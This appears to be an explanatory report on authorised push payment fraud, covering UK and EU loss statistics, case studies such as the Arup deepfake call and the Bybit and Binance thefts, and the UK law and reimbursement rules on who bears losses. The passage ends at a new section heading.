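Malicious redirection caused 52% of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 and 24% in 2025. Its share of cases fell from 30% to 11% over the same period, while losses to malicious payees more than doubled.

Investment scams account for nearly half of that increase, although losses from them were lower in 2023 than in 2020 before doubling over the next two years. Losses from purchase scams rose more steadily, increasing every year from £51.1 million in 2020 to £118.1 million in 2025. Losses from romance and advance fee scams were also higher in 2025 than in 2020, so the increase does not come from a single type of scam.

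This matters for any control that checks only where the money is going, such as a payee-name check or the list of allowed payees in a signed mandate. If such a control had stopped every malicious redirection, it would have prevented £220 million of the £421 million lost to APP fraud in 2020, and £139 million of the £576 million lost in 2025. The other £437 million in 2025 would still have gone to the people the victims intended to pay, because those people were the ones deceiving them.

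Even that estimate is generous, because a caller who claims to be from the bank can prepare the victim for an unfamiliar name on the account, and some criminals would switch to investment or purchase scams. A control that addresses a small share of losses can still be useful. Redirection losses may have fallen partly because name checks work, and if so, removing the checks would bring those losses back. UK Finance says advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably explain the fall in impersonation of police and bank staff, but it has not tested this. Field data on name checks are a better guide to cause than annual totals.

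Checks on an account's history, or on complaints from other victims, can catch some malicious payees as well.

Redirection caused 58% of the APP losses on business accounts in 2025 (£43.7 million of £75.6 million), against 19% on personal accounts. Invoice and mandate scams alone cost businesses £28 million, or about £23,000 a case. According to UK Finance, this is because firms regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot. The builder's client in case C is therefore a fairly typical business victim, and checking the payee should help an agent that pays a firm's invoices more than one that shops for a consumer. Redirection's share of business losses has fallen, though, from 81% in 2020.

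### Where scams start and how the money leaves

Two thirds of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in 2025 started online, but these caused only 32% of the losses because so many were small purchase scams. Phone calls and text messages started 17% of cases and caused 28% of losses. Email accounted for 1% of cases and 7% of losses.

These percentages come from what victims told their banks in a subset of closed cases, and UK Finance cannot check them. The share of losses whose origin banks could not establish also rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025. The share of cases that started online fell from 78% to 66%. If unknown cases are excluded, it fell from 79% to 74%, while the online share of losses rose from about 38% to 42%. For the first half of 2026, Business Quarter reports that 58% of cases started online, and that online platforms and telecoms each accounted for a third of losses.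 UK Finance, which has an interest in the results because its members pay the refunds, uses these numbers to argue that technology and telecoms companies should help pay for fraud prevention.

Faster Payments carried 80% of APP losses in 2025. Two smaller routes grew much more quickly:

- International transfers rose from 3,123 payments worth £22.7 million in 2020 to 12,312 payments worth £69.6 million in 2025.
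- Transfers between two accounts at the same bank rose from 1,646 payments in 2023 to 17,959 in 2025. They were mostly small, and the 2025 total was only £9.2 million.

The dates give little support to the idea that fraudsters sent victims' money overseas to avoid the reimbursement requirement, which does not cover payments to accounts abroad. International losses nearly doubled in 2024, but the rule was in force for less than three months of that year. Losses through Faster Payments, which the rule covers, also rose by 20% in 2025. The growth in same-bank transfers is more surprising, because one firm holds both accounts and can examine them and freeze the money without having to alert another firm. UK Finance does not explain the increase.

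In open banking, a customer starts a bank transfer from a third party's app or website. Open Banking, the organisation behind the UK standards, found that about one in 6,000 such payments was fraudulent in 2025, against one in 2,500 across the payments industry. More than two thirds of the reported open banking fraud cases were APP fraud. The June 2026 monitor (Open Banking, 2026) also found less fraud in variable recurring payments than in single payments. For variable recurring payments, the customer gives a standing permission with limits, much like an open mandate for an AI agent. I doubt the limits explain all of the difference, because firms have mainly used these permissions to move money between a customer's own accounts, which involves no payment to a stranger.

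### Figures from other European countries

The main series outside Britain is in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compiled from data reported by payment firms across the European Economic Area. Fraud by credit transfer, the EU term for an ordinary bank transfer, came to €2.5 billion in 2024, 24% more than in 2023.

The returns classify fraud by whether the fraudster gave the instruction, altered the payer's instruction, or manipulated the payer into giving it. Manipulation rose from 65% of fraudulent credit transfers by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024, or from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion. The other two kinds together stayed at around €0.7 billion, so the growth in manipulation added to the older frauds rather than replacing them.

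Altered instructions, as in case A, made up 1% or 2% of the value. Dynamic linking may be one reason the figure is so low.

Card payments made with strong customer authentication had lower fraud rates than those made without it. Card fraud rates were also about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply, than for domestic payments. Credit transfers with strong authentication, however, had higher fraud rates than those without it. The EBA and ECB think this is because firms apply it to larger and riskier payments, which seems right. A simple comparison of fraud rates therefore can't measure how much fraud authentication prevents. In its press release on the report, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that the manipulation of payers will require new measures.

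The same press release describes the overall fraud rate as stable at about 0.002% of the value of payments, although the value of fraud rose by 17%. Because the rate is rounded to one digit, it could rise by a fifth without changing the published figure.

In Cyprus, manipulation of the payer accounted for 59% of fraudulent credit transfers in the first half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026), but as the headline suggests, the growth there came from cards. In Ireland, fraud losses rose by more than a quarter to €180 million in 2025, according to central bank figures in The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). That total fits the general rise but does not separate losses caused by deceiving payers from those caused by stolen credentials.

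### What the figures leave out

UK Finance counts a case only when a customer has lost money and a bank has confirmed the fraud. Its figures therefore omit people who are too embarrassed to tell their bank or who still believe a fraudulent investment is real. Surveys can reach some of these people, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covers both experience of fraud and reporting.

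Each case is an account rather than a person, so someone who pays a fraudster from two accounts is counted twice. The figures also don't cover every firm. UK Finance lists 35 contributors to its 2026 report, and Revolut, a large app-based competitor to the banks, is not among them.

A bigger problem for the trend is that UK Finance records a loss when a firm confirms the fraud, which for an investment or romance scam can be years after the first payment. Some of the money in the 2025 figures therefore left victims' accounts in 2024 or earlier. UK Finance accepts this but doubts that it explains the whole increase in malicious payee fraud. Frontier Economics' evaluation, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow (2026), dated fraud by when it occurred and found that losses fell in the first year of mandatory reimbursement.

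Revisions can also change the apparent trend. When UK Finance first published its 2024 figures, Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported that APP cases had fallen by 20% and that losses were just over £450 million. In the 2026 edition, the losses for 2024 are £484 million and the number of cases is almost the same as in 2023. The 2025 figures could also be revised, so a difference of a few per cent between years is weak evidence of a real change.

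Comparisons between series need similar care. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) calls its comparison with UK Finance's data indicative, and UK Finance's figures include international payments and larger businesses that fall outside the reimbursement rules. The EBA and ECB also warn that legal thinking has changed since the EBA wrote its reporting guidelines in 2018, and that one can no longer assume the payer authorised every payment that passed authentication.

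The most serious gap in these figures for judging an approval step is that they leave out failed attempts. UK Finance publishes the value of unauthorised fraud that banks prevented, but no such figure for authorised push payment (APP) fraud. If a warning makes a customer abandon a £15,000 transfer to a fraudster, the payment is never recorded as a case.

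## Case reports: how fraudsters persuade the person who approves

A payment record shows what a victim approved but seldom why. Reports of individual frauds describe what the fraudster told the victim and how the fraudster kept the victim from checking it.

In each of the five scams below, the victim logs in and approves the payment, so strong customer authentication and dynamic linking work as designed.

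| Scam | What the victim believes | What the fraudster shows them | What they authorise | Other checks it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe account" call | Their money is at risk and has to move | A caller who knows personal details | A transfer of savings to an account the caller supplies | The bank's question about the reason for the payment |
| Changed invoice | A real supplier has a new bank account | An email within a genuine conversation | A payment they really owe, to the wrong account | The firm's comparison of the invoice with the order |
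| Request from an executive | The boss needs a confidential payment | Emails, chat messages or a video call | Transfers they have the authority to make at work | The firm's payment limits |
| Romance | A partner needs help | Months of messages and photos | Many payments, often small | Limits on single payments |
| Investment | Their money is growing | A rising balance on a website, or a small payout | A deposit, then larger ones | A payee-name check |

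### "Safe account" calls and changed invoices

In a "safe account" fraud, the caller claims to work for the victim's bank or the police and says that criminals have got into the account. The victim logs in, types the account number the caller reads out, and approves the transfer. Because the victim thinks this is a security procedure, the one-time code and the fingerprint check fit the story and may even make it more convincing. In the Philipp case, which reached the UK Supreme Court in 2023, a couple sent £700,000 abroad believing they were protecting it.

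Carter's *Confirm Not Command* (2023) analysed exchanges between telephone fraudsters and their victims. The callers first established a relationship and an expectation that the victim would follow through, which let them gain compliance without the alarm that an order could cause. By the time the payment screen appears, the victim has already agreed to a series of smaller requests, and approving the transfer is the next step.

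A fraudster who alters an invoice has to pretend less, because everything on it except the account number may be true. A clerk who compares the invoice with the order finds the right job and price, since the fraudster copied both.

Sometimes the name on the bank account also matches the supplier's. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, ran a fraud that took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook using invoices that appeared to come from a hardware manufacturer they did business with. He had registered a company in Latvia under the manufacturer's name and opened bank accounts for it. He pleaded guilty in New York in 2019.

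### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. The message concerned a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The University of Hong Kong's notice *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that the employee suspected phishing. Then the employee joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues, and stopped doubting. Over about a week they made 15 transfers to five local accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

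The call was a deepfake: the fraudsters had used AI to imitate real people's faces and voices. In *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, Hong Kong's Secretary for Security said police believed the fraudsters had made the video from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The video was prerecorded, so the employee and the supposed officer never interacted. The fraudsters ended the meeting under a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

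A single question to the chief financial officer might therefore have exposed the fraud. In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, police inspector Tyler Chan explained that employees tend not to ask one because subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and because the fraudsters claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given instructions. The hurry pressures the victim and hides the fact that a recording can't answer.

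Arup told CNN that its internal systems had not been compromised, according to *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. The employee was who they appeared to be, meant to send the money, and saw where it was going. They were wrong about who had asked for the transfer and why, so this is a version of case C.

Deepfakes were still rarely used this way. Hong Kong police had recorded only three fraud cases involving the technology between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. One of the others, in May 2024, was almost a repeat. An employee at a trading company received a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer in the UK, spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting, and was told to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account.

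The Hong Kong Government relayed police advice to ask the person on screen to turn their head, to test them with questions, and to confirm requests for money by phone. The head-turning test relies on weaknesses in the deepfake software, so better software can defeat it. A phone call to a number the employee already has works no matter how good the fake is.

### How romance and investment scams build up

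The fraud at Arup was over in a week, while a romance scam can go on for a year or more. Carter explains in *Inside Romance Frauds* that a fraudster who asked for money straight away could alarm the victim into ending the relationship, so the fraudster first builds up the victim's sense of being in control. Later requests for money may concern an illness or another emergency. In *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit*, Carter (2021) found demands "shrouded in a health narrative", along with emotive language and efforts to isolate the victim.

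Each payment can look unremarkable. TechRepublic's *UK Banks Pressed to Act as Romance Scams Cost Victims £100m* describes a victim who made 403 payments in a year, totalling £72,000, without the bank noticing the pattern. The victim made more than one payment a day on average, each worth about £180. Another victim sent over £428,000. Someone who has already approved hundreds of payments to help a partner is unlikely to reconsider the whole relationship before approving another, and nothing on the approval screen gives them a reason to reconsider it.

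Investment scams give the victim evidence of success instead of affection. A close relative, the task-based job scam, makes the method easy to see. Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, describe how it works:

1. An unsolicited message offers simple online work, such as rating products.
2. The victim does a few tasks and receives small payments, which are real.
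3. To unlock better-paid tasks, the victim has to deposit their own money, often in cryptocurrency.
4. The promised earnings never arrive.

In task-based scams, the fraudster first pays the victim a little money to gain their trust. Waiting to be paid before trusting a stranger is a sensible precaution, and a cautious person might well take it. American consumers reported no task-based scams in 2020, about 5,000 in 2023, and about 20,000 in the first half of 2024.

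### Why victims mislead their own bank

A bank that suspects fraud can ask the customer what the payment is for. In 42% of the romance fraud cases that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed, the victim did not give the true reason when asked, according to the FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*. The review covered 60 cases at six firms, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on detecting and responding to romance fraud from PSPs* (2025), so this is about 25 people. Fraudsters did not necessarily tell all of them to lie. Some may have been embarrassed or thought their love life was none of the bank's business.

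In the romance frauds Carter studied, fraudsters urged secrecy as a way to preserve the relationship and protect the victim's happiness. In a "safe account" call, the fraudster may say that bank staff are under investigation, so the victim must not tell them anything. The victim then expects the bank to try to stop the payment. When a cashier asks a worried question, the victim has more reason to trust the fraudster, whose prediction has come true.

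The fraudster may give the customer a cover story, such as home improvements or a loan to a relative, to use when the bank asks what the payment is for. This defeats the purpose of the question, because the customer is repeating the fraudster's answer. If the bank chooses its warning based on the stated purpose, it will then warn the customer about the wrong scam.

Banks can still use facts that the victim cannot misreport. The bank could have seen the 403 payments in its own records.

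### When a second approver helps

Many firms require two people to approve a large payment. This works well against a dishonest employee, who would have to recruit a colleague, and against a thief who has stolen one person's password. How much it helps against deception depends on where the second person gets their information.

Suppose that one approver misses 70 out of 100 fraudulent requests. If a second approver also misses 70%, and the two make their mistakes independently, both miss only 49 of the 100. But if the second approver reads the same convincing email and is fooled whenever the first one is, both still miss 70. In general,

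P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The second factor is close to 1 when both people rely on the same false source. It may be even higher if the second approver assumes the first has already checked.

Fraudsters can also supply the second opinion themselves. The Arup employee rightly suspected the message, but found confirmation in a meeting that the same message had invited them to. Several colleagues on the call appeared to accept the request, but the same fraudster had faked them all. Real colleagues might not have helped much either. The Standard reports that, according to police, the fraudsters had also told other employees to attend, and had contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. A second approver from the same meeting would have remembered the same instructions.

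When an invoice gives a new account number, the second approver should call the builder on the phone number in the original contract. One person making that call is a better check than five people reading the email. Records can also provide independent information, since a colleague who looks up last year's payments will see a different account number.

### Bybit: several signers and one false screen

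*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that thieves took about $1.46 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. The money was in a "cold" wallet, which is kept offline for safety, and at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction.

Earlier that month, the thieves first used social engineering to deceive a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose software Bybit used to collect signatures. The developer had no authority over Bybit's money. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the attackers took over the developer's computer and stole temporary access keys to Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account. They timed their activity to match the developer's working hours to avoid notice.

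Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the rest from the altered code:

1. The attackers changed the Safe{Wallet} web page so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers.
2. When a signer approved a transfer, the page saved a copy of the real transaction and put a different one in its place.
3. The signer's wallet signed the replacement.
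4. The page restored the original details and sent them on, together with the signature on the replacement, for the next signer.
5. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the replacement transaction themselves.

The replacement transaction let the attackers' code run with the wallet's powers. That code replaced the program controlling the wallet, so the attackers could then take everything in it. The amount in the signed transaction was zero, so a spending limit that checked only the amount would not have stopped it.

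The Bybit incident is case B on a large scale. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said that all the signers had seen the correct address on screen. The extra signatures added little protection because every signer looked at a page from the same compromised source.

The signers' devices could have given them information independent of the web page. Some hardware wallets display the main fields of a transaction, while others show only a code that people can't interpret. Even the fuller display leaves part of the transaction as a long string of characters, and Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit had intentionally signed a similar-looking transaction in January. They conclude that the signers trusted the web page and did not check the rest carefully. That is a fair description, although few people would have understood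 what the devices displayed.

Two suggested remedies would have given the signers independent information. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends running a verification program on a separate, secure computer and comparing its result with the hardware wallet's, character by character. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed rules. A rule that allowed only ordinary transfers would have blocked this transaction without relying on anyone to stay attentive late in a routine task.

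### Binance and the disputed AI tool

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was more than four times as large. Hackers took over $6.3 billion in October 2026, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies involvement. Binance's own investigation, which Reuters summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, gives this sequence:

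- In June an employee on the wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
- In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after an interview with a fictitious company.
- On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' computers.
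- On 29 October they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to launch the theft. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

The most elaborate deception was a fake job interview. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) describes a "project director" who approached the engineer on a genuine job site and arranged interviews with an "HR representative" and a "CEO". The fraudsters shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. They then set a technical assignment that contained the malicious code.

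None of the four cases fits the theft itself, because nobody at Binance approved the transfers. The attackers gave the instructions using stolen access, so this was unauthorised fraud, and the assumption that failed was key custody. The engineer's decision to run the assignment resembles case D, with a program in place of a payment. The file came from the people the engineer thought they were dealing with, but those people were frauds. The engineer meant to open that file, so a signed approval for running it would have been genuine.

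People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded by saying that AI is "making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Landymore's headline attributes the theft to "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. The employee in June was trying to install an AI coding tool, but a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software, infected the computer. The employee had reached that copy through a malicious advertisement, which could also have happened to someone installing a text editor.

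Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the hijacked internal tool was the only new element, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the rest was a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an excessively broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Greig reports that the laundering was automated too, but that Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thought people were probably supervising ordinary automation rather than leaving it to an AI agent.

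Segal's account fits the published sequence best. The attackers needed to move from one computer to two others, and the AI tool helped them do it, though they might have found another way. The tool matters because it was trusted software inside the company. The attackers could use it because they already controlled an employee's computer, so checking that the request came from that computer would not have helped.

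Segal also noticed that an engineer who suspects the assignment was malicious has to tell their employer that they were interviewing elsewhere, perhaps on a company laptop. The fake interview therefore gives victims a reason to keep quiet without being asked, much as a romance fraudster's appeal to privacy does. Segal had no evidence that this delayed a report at Binance, but suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such a mistake.

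### How much does urgency matter?

Urgency and secrecy recur in these cases, but that does not show how well they work. Investigators write about frauds that succeeded and were reported. They rarely know how many other employees received the same message and deleted it, or how many honest requests were just as urgent. Victims also reconstruct their reasons after learning of the fraud, and concern for reputation may affect how firms describe what went wrong.

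Anagha and colleagues tried to compare people who paid with people who did not. They surveyed 91 people connected with a university in Hyderabad, India, of whom 37 had come across a suspicious job offer in the past year. Four of the 11 who reported urgency or time pressure paid, and none of the other 26 did. If urgency had nothing to do with payment, there would be about a 1 in 200 chance that all four payers would be among those 11. No other cue was as strongly associated with paying.

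However, the study gives two different numbers of payers, four in the analysis of urgency and 16 in the description of the sample. Only 11 people reported urgency, so if 16 paid, at least five did so without reporting it, and "none out of 26" cannot be right. The larger number is also used in the analysis of sunk costs, the tendency to continue because one has already invested time or effort. Of those who felt this strongly, 60% paid, compared with 32% of the others, but in a sample this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

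The finding about urgency is plausible and agrees with what the police said about Arup. But it is based on four people's memories, and people who lost money may be more likely to remember being rushed.

The Payment Systems Regulator's 2025 survey is larger, with 506 people who said they had sent money to a fraudster since November 2024. It covered the type of fraud but not what the fraudsters had told them. Among UK adults generally, 26% said someone had targeted them by impersonating a business, and 2% said they had fallen victim to this. For purchase fraud, the figures were 11% and 9%. People can only report attempts they recognised, and a fake shop looks like any other until the goods fail to arrive, so these figures don't mean that purchase scams nearly always succeed.

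Victims in the survey were more likely than other adults to be young, male and living in cities. Half of them trusted social media companies at least slightly to act in their interests if a payment went wrong, compared with 31% of all adults. The survey's report suggests that trusting people may be more exposed to fraud. However, the sample came from an online panel, and 60% of the victims had lost less than £200, so the survey provides little evidence about people who lose their savings in a romance or investment scam.

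About a quarter of the victims had not reported the fraud to anyone. Among the 109 people who had not tried to get their money back, 32% said they thought it was their own fault and 26% said they felt embarrassed. Unreported fraud helps the fraudster with the next victim, whose bank will find no complaint from the earlier victim about the account receiving the money.

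## Statutes and judgments: who bears the loss when a deceived customer pays

Once the fraudster has moved the money on, either the customer or a payment firm has to bear the loss. Traditionally, the bank bears it only if the customer didn't authorise the payment. The UK Supreme Court derived this rule from the nature of a bank account in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). The money in an account is a debt the bank owes the customer, and the bank reduces that debt by paying people on the customer's instructions. A bank that pays someone without the customer's authority has spent its own money, so it can't deduct the payment from the account. If the customer authorised the payment, the bank has done what it promised and owes the customer that much less.

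Legislation has strengthened customers' protection against unauthorised payments. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment service provider that learns of an unauthorised payment must refund it by the end of the next business day, but the regulations do not require a refund for a payment that the customer authorised.

Whether a deceived customer gets a refund can depend on who makes the transfer. In a Polish case, a supposed buyer on a sales website sent a seller a link to a copy of her bank's site, where she entered her login details. The fraudster used them to transfer about €700, and the bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), the bank had to refund her immediately. It could withhold the refund only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud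 and reported them to the authorities. The bank may later try to recover the money from her, but it must then prove gross negligence. This rule would not have helped her if the fraudster had persuaded her to make the transfer herself.

### Philipp v Barclays

In February 2018 someone claiming to work for the FCA convinced Dr Robin Philipp that his savings were in danger. He moved £950,000 into the Barclays account of his wife, Fiona. In March she went to a branch twice and asked the bank to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. Dr Philipp told the cashier, falsely, that he had dealt with the first company before. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and she confirmed it.

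A police officer had warned the Philipps before the first transfer, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. After the police contacted Barclays, the bank froze the account. The couple then tried to get the block lifted so they could send another £250,000.

No stronger authentication would have helped, because the account holder had come to the branch in person. Mrs Philipp instead argued that Barclays should not have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The High Court dismissed her claim without a trial and the Court of Appeal revived it. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Barclays. Its reasoning runs as follows:

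1. A bank must promptly carry out a clear, valid instruction from a customer who has the money. The wisdom of the payment is the customer's concern.
2. A bank must also use reasonable care, but this duty applies only where the instruction is unclear or leaves the bank a choice. If a customer asks the bank to stop a cheque and gives the right payee but the wrong cheque number, for example, care may require the bank to ask which cheque they mean. Mrs Philipp's instructions were clear.
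3. She really did intend the payments. A lie caused her intention, but it was still her intention.
4. Her right to undo the transaction was a right against the fraudster. Barclays had not deceived her, so she had no such right against the bank.
5. Her contract contained no express promise to block suspicious payments, and a court can't add one merely because it would be good policy. Parliament and regulators have to decide that.

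The bank is therefore responsible for the first three of the four questions about an instruction: who sent it, whether anyone altered it, and whether the customer consented. Mrs Philipp's counsel tried to treat the fourth question as part of the third by arguing that she had not "really intended" to pay criminals. The court rejected this argument, quoting an earlier judgment: "Fraud does not negative a state of mind." This seems right as an account of consent, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss, and the court did not claim that it did.

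The judgment also describes a New Zealand case in which a bank refused a payment because it reasonably believed that making it would assist a breach of trust. There turned out to be no wrongdoing, and the bank had no defence when the customer sued. Under these rules, a bank may be liable for blocking an honest payment by mistake, but it is not liable for paying a fraudster on clear instructions. Since October 2024, British regulations have reduced this risk by allowing a PSP to delay a payment for up to 72 more hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

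A bank's duty to pay does not require it to break the law, and it may refuse a payment that would make it commit a money-laundering offence. The court left open whether a bank must hold back a payment when it knows something about it that the customer does not. According to the law firm Travers Smith, Mrs Philipp could still pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money. She had reported the fraud on 27 March, and the bank began trying on 31 May.

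### When the person giving the instruction is the thief

Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on a line of cases named after Quincecare, a company that borrowed money to buy four chemist's shops. Its chairman instructed the bank to send the money to a firm of solicitors, then had it moved to the United States for himself. In cases like this, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect the person giving the instruction must stop and ask questions.

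The chairman had the power to give payment instructions, and the signature was genuine. The UK Supreme Court used the law of agency to explain why a bank still had to question the chairman's instruction but not Mrs Philipp's. An agent has authority only to act honestly for the principal, since nobody would sensibly authorise an agent to steal from them. An instruction that the agent gives in order to steal is therefore not the principal's instruction.

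The bank can't see the agent's motives, so the law protects it if it reasonably relies on the agent's *apparent authority*, which is the authority the principal has led the bank to believe the agent has. That protection ends when a reasonable banker would have noticed signs of dishonesty and made inquiries. If the bank pays without asking, the payment is unauthorised and the bank can't charge it to the customer's account.

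Suppose the firm in the builder example employs a bookkeeper who can make payments alone. If the bookkeeper sends £8,000 to an accomplice and the bank ignores obvious warning signs, the loss may fall on the bank. If the bookkeeper believes the false email about the builder's new account and pays the fraudster, the firm has authorised the payment, because its agent acted honestly and within their powers. An employee in the position of the one at Arup falls on this second side of the line, even though the loss was far larger. (The test turns on honesty, which makes it awkward to apply to an AI agent that a prompt injection has misled.)

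### How Britain came to require refunds

The campaign to change the second half of the traditional rule began well before *Philipp*. In September 2016 the Consumers' Association, better known as Which?, made a super-complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator. This is a formal complaint that some feature of a market is significantly harming its users. Which? argued that banks could do more to prevent APP fraud and would if they had to refund the victims. It wanted the obligation to refund to cover the banks that held the fraudsters' accounts too.

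The first result was a voluntary scheme, the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code of 2019, under which participating firms agreed to refund victims in certain cases. They could refuse if, for example, the customer had ignored an effective warning or had no reasonable basis for believing the payment was genuine. Only ten PSPs had signed up by July 2023, so whether a victim had any claim under the code depended on where they banked.

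Compulsory refunds needed a change in the law. Under the Payment Services Regulations, a PSP that sends money to the account number on the payment order has executed the order correctly, even if the account belongs to a fraudster. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 removed this obstacle for payments that follow fraud or dishonesty, and required the Payment Systems Regulator to introduce refunds for payments over Faster Payments. The Act became law on 29 June 2023, two weeks before the Supreme Court said that compulsory refunds were a question for Parliament.

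The most contested detail was the cap on reimbursement. In December 2023 the Payment Systems Regulator set it at £415,000 a claim, the most the Financial Ombudsman Service could then award. On 25 September 2024, less than two weeks before the rules took effect, the regulator confirmed a cut to £85,000, the amount of a bank deposit that the state-backed compensation scheme then protected. Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR confirms maximum level of reimbursement for Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) records the change. Banking Exchange's *UK Mandates Banks to Reimburse Bank Transfer Fraud Victims* attributes the cut to lobbying by banks. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) mentions repeated industry concerns about payment firms' solvency and their investors' confidence.

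Those concerns had some basis, since a £415,000 claim that would be minor for Barclays could seriously harm a young payments company. The lower cap was still expected to cover 99.8% of cases in full and 90% of losses by value. The two figures differ because a few people lose very large sums.

### What the British rules require

The reimbursement requirement took effect on 7 October 2024. Parallel rules from the Bank of England cover CHAPS, a system for large payments that people use mainly when buying a house. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) consolidates the policy:

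| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, micro-enterprises and charities |
| Who pays | The sending PSP refunds the customer and can recover 50% from the receiving PSP |
| Maximum | £85,000 a claim |
| Excess | The sending PSP may deduct up to £100 a claim |
| Time limit for claiming | 13 months after the last payment in the fraud |
| Time limit for refunding | Five business days, with pauses for gathering information; a decision by the 35th business day at the latest |
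| Grounds for refusing a victim | Fraud or gross negligence by the customer |
| Vulnerable customers | No excess and no refusal for gross negligence; the £85,000 cap still applies |

The policy covers both malicious redirection and malicious payee scams, so cases C and D both qualify.

If the builder's client is a micro-enterprise and loses £8,000 in case C, its bank can deduct the £100 excess and refund £7,900. It recovers £3,950 from the fraudster's bank, so each bank bears £3,950. If the client's bank chooses not to charge the excess, it refunds the full £8,000 but still recovers only £3,950, so it bears the extra £100 itself.

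The excess and the cap apply per claim, and a claim can include many payments. A romance victim who made 403 payments would lose £100 to the excess, not £40,300. The 13-month limit runs from the last payment, which also helps victims of long frauds, who may not realise what has happened until the end.

A PSP can refuse a refund if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent in failing to meet the "consumer standard of caution". This standard has four parts:

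- The customer should pay attention to specific warnings from their PSP or a national authority such as the police. The warning has to be about this payment and give a clear assessment of how likely it is to be a scam.
- The customer should report the fraud promptly once they know or suspect it.
- The customer should answer reasonable questions about the claim.
- The customer should report the fraud to the police, or let the PSP do so, if the PSP asks.

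The regulator interprets gross negligence as a "significant degree of carelessness", which is a harder test for the PSP to meet than ordinary negligence. A customer who clicked past a general message that fraud is rising has not failed the first part, because such a message would not count as a specific warning.

The PSP has to assess whether a customer's circumstances made them especially susceptible to the particular fraud, so being in difficulty does not automatically qualify a customer for this protection. Where the circumstances did have that effect, the regulator sees less point in an incentive to be careful, because the customer was less able to respond to it.

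The rules do not cover payments to accounts abroad, card payments, cash or payments for unlawful purposes. They also do not cover someone who moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends cryptocurrency to the fraudster. Larger businesses are excluded, and so are customers in a civil dispute with a genuine supplier. In case D, therefore, a refund of almost £8,000 can depend on whether the builder ever meant to do the work, which may be hard to establish within 35 business days.

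The Philipps would still recover nothing today, because their money went abroad. If it had gone to British accounts, they could have claimed at most £85,000 of their £700,000. Their bank could also have argued that they were grossly negligent to ignore a police officer's warning, unless it found them vulnerable.

The regulator also required PSPs to include the right to a refund in their customer contracts by 9 April 2025, so customers can enforce it in court. The court in *Philipp* had based its decision partly on the absence of such a term from the contract. A dissatisfied customer can also take the PSP's decision to the Financial Ombudsman Service without suing.

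### The EU will refund some frauds and not others

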